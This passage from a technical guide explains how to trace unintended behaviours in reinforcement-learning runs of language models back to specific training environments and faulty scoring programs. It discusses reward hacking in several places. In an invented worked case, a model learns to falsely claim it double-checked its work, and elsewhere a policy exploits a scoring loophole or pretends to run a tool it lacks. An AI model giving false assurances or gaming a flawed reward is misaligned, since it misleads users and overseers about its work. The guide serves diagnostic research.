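Direct evidence also shows that gradient scores can mislead in GRPO even without such a rule. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behavior with a known cause in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A short supervised stage first taught the model to answer one nonsense word with another. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, a bonus rewarded about half of the attempts that contained the second word. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the rewarded attempts cut the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing an equal number of other attempts changed nothing.

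Nautiyal then tested whether attribution could pick out the rewarded attempts from the gradients of whole training steps. About 40% of the standard methods' picks were correct, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking steps by gradient size, with no reference to the behavior, did about as well and beat the targeted methods in two of three runs. This worked because a large gradient mostly indicates a step with many mixed groups, and the bonus had created mixed groups. Among the steps in which the bonus was active, no method did noticeably better than chance.

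The same confusion could arise between environments, because an environment with many groups that pass the filter will tend to have large summed gradients, whatever it teaches. If a ranking by influence is the same as a ranking by gradient size or trained share, it provides little information about the behavior.

Scores for single attempts were unstable. Nautiyal measured how often a method ranked an attempt with the behavior above one without it from the same group, after adjusting for the probability the model assigned to each text. Ranking by the direction of the gradient scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three runs, where chance is 0.5, but a fresh set of attempts from the second model gave 0.53 instead of 0.62. An investigator should therefore repeat the scoring with new attempts and, where possible, other seeds.

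The choice of target made a more consistent difference. Nautiyal computed one target gradient from places where the model itself produced the nonsense word, and another from replies that artificially began with it. The gradient of the word's own tokens had a positive cosine similarity with the first target in all three runs, ranging from 0.11 to 0.30. With the artificial target, the similarity was near zero in two runs and negative in the third. For a model that slips into English, the target should therefore come from answers in which the model did so.

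## Investigating a suspect environment from logs to verdict

An investigation usually starts with an unintended behavior and a suspect environment. The environment's scoring program may have a fault that rewards the behavior, or the environment may only have changed how much the policy trained on something else. Much of the work of distinguishing these two cases happens before any retraining and depends on the run's logs.

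### Confirming the behavior and dating its onset

Chance alone can produce strange models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model with GRPO 60 times, using the same prompts in the same order, and the resulting models behaved very differently. Many claimed to have feelings, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. The model graded its own answers, so a small early leaning could reinforce itself. Runs with ordinary scoring programs probably vary less, but one odd run is still weak evidence against any environment.

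Zhong also found that many of the trained models answered "Yes" to almost any question, so their claims to have feelings meant little. A test for a suspect behavior therefore needs control prompts that a model with only that behavior would answer normally.

Some behaviors begin before reinforcement learning. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. On mathematics problems, the model often pretended to run a Python algebra library that it had no access to, and it did so more when the prompt contained LaTeX, a typesetting code. The paper traced this behavior to worked examples that the model had imitated before reinforcement learning. In one mathematics dataset, 65% of the answers used the library and 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, whereas only 0.07% of prompts in the other mathematics datasets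 contained LaTeX. The behavior persisted through later reinforcement learning on mathematics, so someone who tested only the finished model might have blamed the mathematics environment. Running the same test on the model from just before reinforcement learning would prevent this mistake, and running it on each saved checkpoint would show when the behavior began.

### What the run has to record

A task or an attempt can drop out of training at many points. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 106-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic, web research and software engineering. The training software can sort tasks into easy, normal and hard pools by observed pass rate and control how many come from each pool. During the run, a filter discarded uniform groups. Tasks with a pass rate of 1 went into the easy pool, and the system never sampled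 them again. If one group of 16 attempts is enough to put a task in the easy pool, a task with a true pass rate of 0.9 has a 19% chance of being permanently removed each time it is sampled.

The system also masked an attempt if the container running its code failed, and it dropped attempts whose text came from more than eight successive versions of the policy. These exclusions can depend on the policy too, since a policy that writes longer answers will have more of them exceed the version limit. Finally, the developers tuned the mixture of domains during training. If they did this in response to the model's scores, their adjustments were another selection rule, which a log of pass rates would not show.

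| Record | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Every task drawn, with its environment, step and policy version, including tasks whose groups the system discarded | Shows what the policy attempted, and supplies the task list for a fixed-schedule run |
| All the scores in each group, and the number of passes | Separates groups that were too easy from groups that were too hard |
| Each admission decision, with the reason | Separates the filter's effect from crashes and stale attempts |
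| Difficulty levels, replay scores, pools and retired tasks at each step | Explains why a task came up or stopped coming up |
| Random seeds, with a separate stream for each environment | Allows paired runs |
| The text of attempts, including a sample of discarded ones | Allows a check of the scores by hand |
| Versions of each scoring program, and every manual change to the mixture | Dates changes that could explain the onset |

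Most of this takes little storage space. A run of 1,000 steps, with 256 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task, produces about four million scores for the admitted groups. The text takes far more space, so a developer might keep all the scores but only a random sample of the text.

The log should record both the scoring program's result and the final reward, because the two can differ. Washbourne and colleagues set the reward to zero whenever part of an answer was extremely repetitive, even if the scoring program had accepted the answer. In a log of only final rewards, these answers would look like ordinary failures.

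### Nominal, generated and trained shares

With these records, an investigator can compare each environment's nominal, trained, and generated shares at each step. The generated share is the environment's proportion of all groups the policy attempted, including discarded ones.

A gap between the nominal and generated shares points to a rule that acts before the policy attempts a task, such as replay, a bandit curriculum or the retirement of mastered tasks. A gap between the generated and trained shares points to the filter. The trained share divided by the generated share equals the fraction of the environment's groups that the filter admits divided by the fraction of all groups that it admits. If the filter admits 90% of an environment's groups and 60% of all groups, the environment's trained share is 1.5 times its generated share.

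Shares at a single step are noisy. An environment with a 5% share of a 256-group batch has about 13 groups, give or take 3 or 4. Averaging over 20 steps reduces this variation from about 27% of the share to about 6%. The investigator can then plot the three shares in a panel above the behavior's rate at each checkpoint.

If the behavior appeared before the environment had contributed any groups to training, the environment did not start it. A rise in the environment's trained share just before the onset is much weaker evidence that the environment did start it. Trained shares always add up to 100%, so when one rises, others must fall. An environment's share also tends to rise when the policy begins to succeed at its tasks, and the new skill may itself cause the behavior. A steady share does not rule out an environment either, because the behavior can develop slowly under constant training.

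The shares at the end of a run can be especially misleading. Suppose an environment's scoring program has a loophole that works on every task. Once the policy has fully learned the loophole, all its attempts pass, and a rule like the one in *INTELLECT-3* removes the tasks. The environment's trained share then falls to almost nothing, even though the policy learned the loophole there a few hundred steps earlier.

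### Reward curves that mislead

The average reward during training, which many developers look at first, depends on which tasks are in the batch. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software. One version earned reward for the tests its finished code passed. Another earned scores from a judge model, which graded only the first 40 steps of each attempt against a list of criteria. The average reward stayed flat in both cases, but the share of unseen bugs the model fixed rose from 44.5% before training to 49.7% with the test reward and 51.6% with the judge's scores. Yao and colleagues attribute the flat curves to changes in the batch, since each step sampled different tasks and dynamic sampling altered the mix further.

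A curve that covers only admitted groups hides even more. With eight attempts per task, suppose the pass rate on a hard environment rises from 0.02 to 0.10. The policy succeeds five times as often, but the average reward in admitted groups rises only from 0.13 to 0.18, because a group must contain at least one success to be admitted. The average can also rise without any learning. If admitted groups average 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in another, a shift in their shares from 50:50 to 20:80 raises the overall average from 0.5 to 0.68.

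A better measure of learning is a fixed set of tasks from each environment, which the policy attempts at regular intervals with no filter.

The choice of reward also changes which groups the filter admits. Yao and colleagues discarded 34.3% of groups for lack of variation when they used the test reward, but 9.9% when they used the judge's scores. In 43.8% of the groups sampled with the judge, all eight attempts would have had the same final outcome, but the system still trained on most of them because the judge's scores differed. Repairing a suspect reward can therefore change how much the policy trains on the environment, as well as what it learns there.

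### Plateaus and faulty scoring programs

Washbourne and colleagues report that when learning stalled, they could usually trace it to one of three causes: tasks that were too easy, tasks that were effectively impossible within the length allowed for an attempt, or a fault in the scoring program or the data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. The first two are visible in the pass counts, because many groups have all passes or all failures. A shortcut is harder to detect because many groups still have mixed results and the reward may be rising, while the score on independently checked tasks stays flat.

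Small scoring errors can dominate what the policy learns once it solves nearly every task. Suppose a scoring program wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers. When the policy is right half the time, only about 2% of the recorded failures are actually correct answers. When the policy is right 99% of the time, about two thirds are.

These errors also affect selection. If the policy solves every task in an environment, a perfect scoring program gives only uniform groups, and the filter removes them all. If the program instead rejects 2% of correct answers, and each task gets 16 attempts, 28% of the groups contain at least one recorded failure and can enter the batch. Everything the policy learns from those groups comes from the program's mistakes. Random mistakes mostly add noise, but if the program tends to reject answers written as fractions, training steadily pushes the policy away from fractions.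 An environment that keeps a large trained share long after the policy has mastered it is therefore worth checking for scoring faults.

False acceptances can do more damage on hard tasks. Washbourne and colleagues divided each advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With binary rewards, one accepted answer among 15 failures then gets an advantage of +15, compared with +3.9 under the usual GRPO formula. If that answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake with the largest advantage a group of 16 can produce.

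An investigator should check accepted and rejected answers by hand, concentrating on groups with mixed results. Senghaas and colleagues found that their rule-based checker rejected a noticeable number of correct mathematics answers, so they had a second model review every rejection. This catches false rejections but misses false acceptances, and a lenient second model would add more of them. If an investigator checks 150 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of accepted answers are wrong.

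If a judge model gives the scores, the check should include features that shouldn't affect them, such as length. Yao and colleagues had a judge score one attempt at each of 500 bugs after every ten steps. The average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, although each attempt's final outcome was fixed. In training, they compared attempts cut off at the same point, because a reward that compared attempts of different lengths would have favored the longer ones.

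### Finding the tasks that carry the behavior

Searching the training data can turn a general suspicion into a specific claim. Murray and colleagues built a tool that starts from an unwanted answer and identifies the features that make it wrong. It then finds the 1,000 most similar features among the training answers and counts the kinds of prompts those answers responded to. Tülu 3, for instance, sometimes wrote code when a user asked an ordinary question in formal language. The tool linked 831 of the 1,000 matches to prompts with formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses were in one coding dataset.

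This is a correlation, and Murray and colleagues used retraining to test a similar one. Tülu 3 would deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 questions about when someone invented something they hadn't, and the correct answer was always a denial. Retraining with fewer of these questions, or with added questions about real inventions, made the model less likely to deny true facts. Leaving out the whole dataset they came from, about 11,000 prompts used to train the model to challenge users' assumptions, reduced these false denials further, so deleting only the most obvious examples would have left part of the cause in place.

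Supplying only a small share of the training tasks does not rule out an environment as the cause of a behavior. Murray and colleagues traced Tülu 3's tendency to credit its own developer with other companies' models to 220 of about 940,000 prompts. That was an accident of supervised training, but small numbers of tasks have also been enough to change a model's behavior in experiments on deliberate poisoning.

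### Result patterns and rival explanations

In the table, X is the suspect environment and Y is another environment in the same run.

| Result | Tempting conclusion | Rival explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing X reduces the behavior | X taught it | Y taught it, and X only helped Y's tasks into the batch | Remove Y and keep X |
| Removing X changes nothing | X is harmless | Tasks that also encourage the behavior took X's places | Remove X with the schedule of the other environments fixed |
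| The behavior survives when X is removed partway through | X is harmless | The policy had already learned it, or later training data contain it | Measure it at the moment of removal, then remove X from the start and search any reused data |
| The behavior appears as X's trained share rises | X taught it | A new skill or a changed scoring program caused both | Repeat the run with X's share fixed and the old program |
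| Repairing X's reward ends the behavior | The fault taught it | The repair changed X's pass rates, and so the mix of tasks | Repeat the repair with fixed shares |
| One run without X lacks the behavior | X taught it | The two runs differ by chance | Repeat both runs with new seeds |

A fixed schedule may not settle the first case. Suppose X teaches the policy to use a command line, Y's tasks require one, and Y's scoring program is faulty. Without X, the policy fails nearly all of Y's tasks even if a fixed list still presents them, so the rewards within Y's groups are uniform and provide no training signal. Removing X therefore ends the behavior even under a fixed schedule, which makes X look responsible. Removing Y while keeping X, or repairing Y's reward, gives a clearer answer. If removing either environment ends the behavior, the behavior depends on both, but only Y's reward needs repair.

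### A worked case

In an invented run, 20% of the finished model's answers contain a false claim that it double-checked its work, up from 1% before reinforcement learning. The run had three environments with equal nominal shares: data-analysis reports (R), customer-service replies (Q) and mathematics (M). Dynamic sampling filled each batch with 512 groups of eight attempts. A developer suspects R because R's scoring program checks whether a report mentions verification.

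The system drew tasks equally from the three environments throughout, so their generated shares stayed at a third. Their trained shares did not.

| Step | R's pass rate | R's trained share | Q's trained share | M's trained share | False assurances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 15% | 28% | 57% | 2% |
| 150 | 0.25 | 51% | 16% | 33% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.50 | 54% | 15% | 31% | 20% |

R's share more than tripled before most of the rise in false assurances, which fits the suspicion. The investigator then reads 200 reports that R's program accepted at step 300. In 90 of them, the analysis is wrong but the report contains a sentence such as "I have verified these results." The program has a fault, but it is still unclear how much of the 20% comes from it.

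The investigator retrains without R and lets task selection adjust. The rate of false assurances is 19%, which seems to rule out R as the cause. But the new run's logs show that Q now supplies 168 groups per batch instead of 78. The investigator reads Q's attempts and finds that Q's judge model also scores replies higher when they contain assurances, whether or not the assurances are true.

In two more conditions, one with R and one without, the investigator keeps the original list of candidate tasks for Q and M, turns refilling off, and scales the updates so that each group from Q and M counts as much as it did before. In the final two conditions, the investigator repairs the scoring. The table gives averages over four runs per condition, with the group counts at step 300.

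| Condition | Groups from R | Groups from Q | Groups from M | False assurances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 276 | 78 | 158 | 20% |
| R removed, selection free | 0 | 168 | 344 | 19% |
| Fixed task list, R included | 276 | 78 | 158 | 20% |
| Fixed task list, R removed | 0 | 78 | 158 | 9% |
| R's program repaired, selection free | 269 | 80 | 163 | 10% |
| R's program and Q's judge repaired, selection free | 269 | 80 | 163 | 2% |

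If the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, each difference between two conditions has a standard error of 1.4 points. The one-point drop under free selection could be chance, but the 11-point drop under the fixed list is too large to be.

Removing R under the original schedule lowers false assurances by 11 points, so R's direct effect is large. In ordinary retraining, extra training on Q adds back about 10 points, which leaves almost no net change. Repairing R's scoring program has nearly the same effect as removing R under a fixed list. The repair lowers R's pass rate from 0.50 to 0.30, but this barely changes the mix of tasks used in training, so the mix cannot explain the improvement. Most of R's effect therefore came from the fault in its scoring program rather than from its tasks.

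The verdict should include both faults. R's program caused about half of the false assurances, and Q's judge accounts for most of the rest. The developer should repair both faults and keep both environments. Dropping R would have removed the model's training in data analysis and left false assurances almost as common as before.

### OpenAI's goblins

The investigation of creature metaphors at OpenAI shows how much can be learned without such runs. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more often. The company did not find this alarming at the time. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation linked it to the "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI's figures imply that responses with that personality averaged about 78 times as many uses of "goblin" as responses without it.

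Part of this concentration could come from the personality's instructions, which asked for playful language. OpenAI's audit of the Nerdy reward is better evidence because it compared answers to the same task, so differences between tasks can't explain the result. The audit does not rule out that the reward favored creatures only because they made answers more playful, but even then the reward would have encouraged them.

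Mentions also rose during training in samples without the Nerdy instructions, so OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to other responses. That is plausible, but another source of reward or training text that favored these mentions could also have caused the rise.

The later evidence is consistent with a behavior that persists after its source is removed. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions by GPT-5.4 fell. Retiring it removed the instructions but did not change the model's training, so the fall shows only that the instructions had been eliciting the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and many of its supervised examples contained the two words. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward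 makes a phrase common in the model's attempts, some of those attempts become supervised examples, and the examples make the phrase even more common. The search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, so a test that counted only goblins would have missed part of the habit.

Because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, the published evidence cannot separate the reward's direct influence from its indirect influence through reused text. Nothing in the account suggests that selecting tasks by performance played a part, and the loop it describes would work with a fixed list of tasks.

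Four training runs from the same starting model could separate the two routes. They would cover each combination of training with or without the Nerdy reward and with or without creature words in the supervised examples. If goblins stayed common in the run with the unfiltered examples but no Nerdy reward, the reused text would be enough to sustain the habit. If they stayed common only in the two runs with the reward, filtering the text would do little to reduce them while the reward remained. If they stayed common in all four, OpenAI would have to look for another source.
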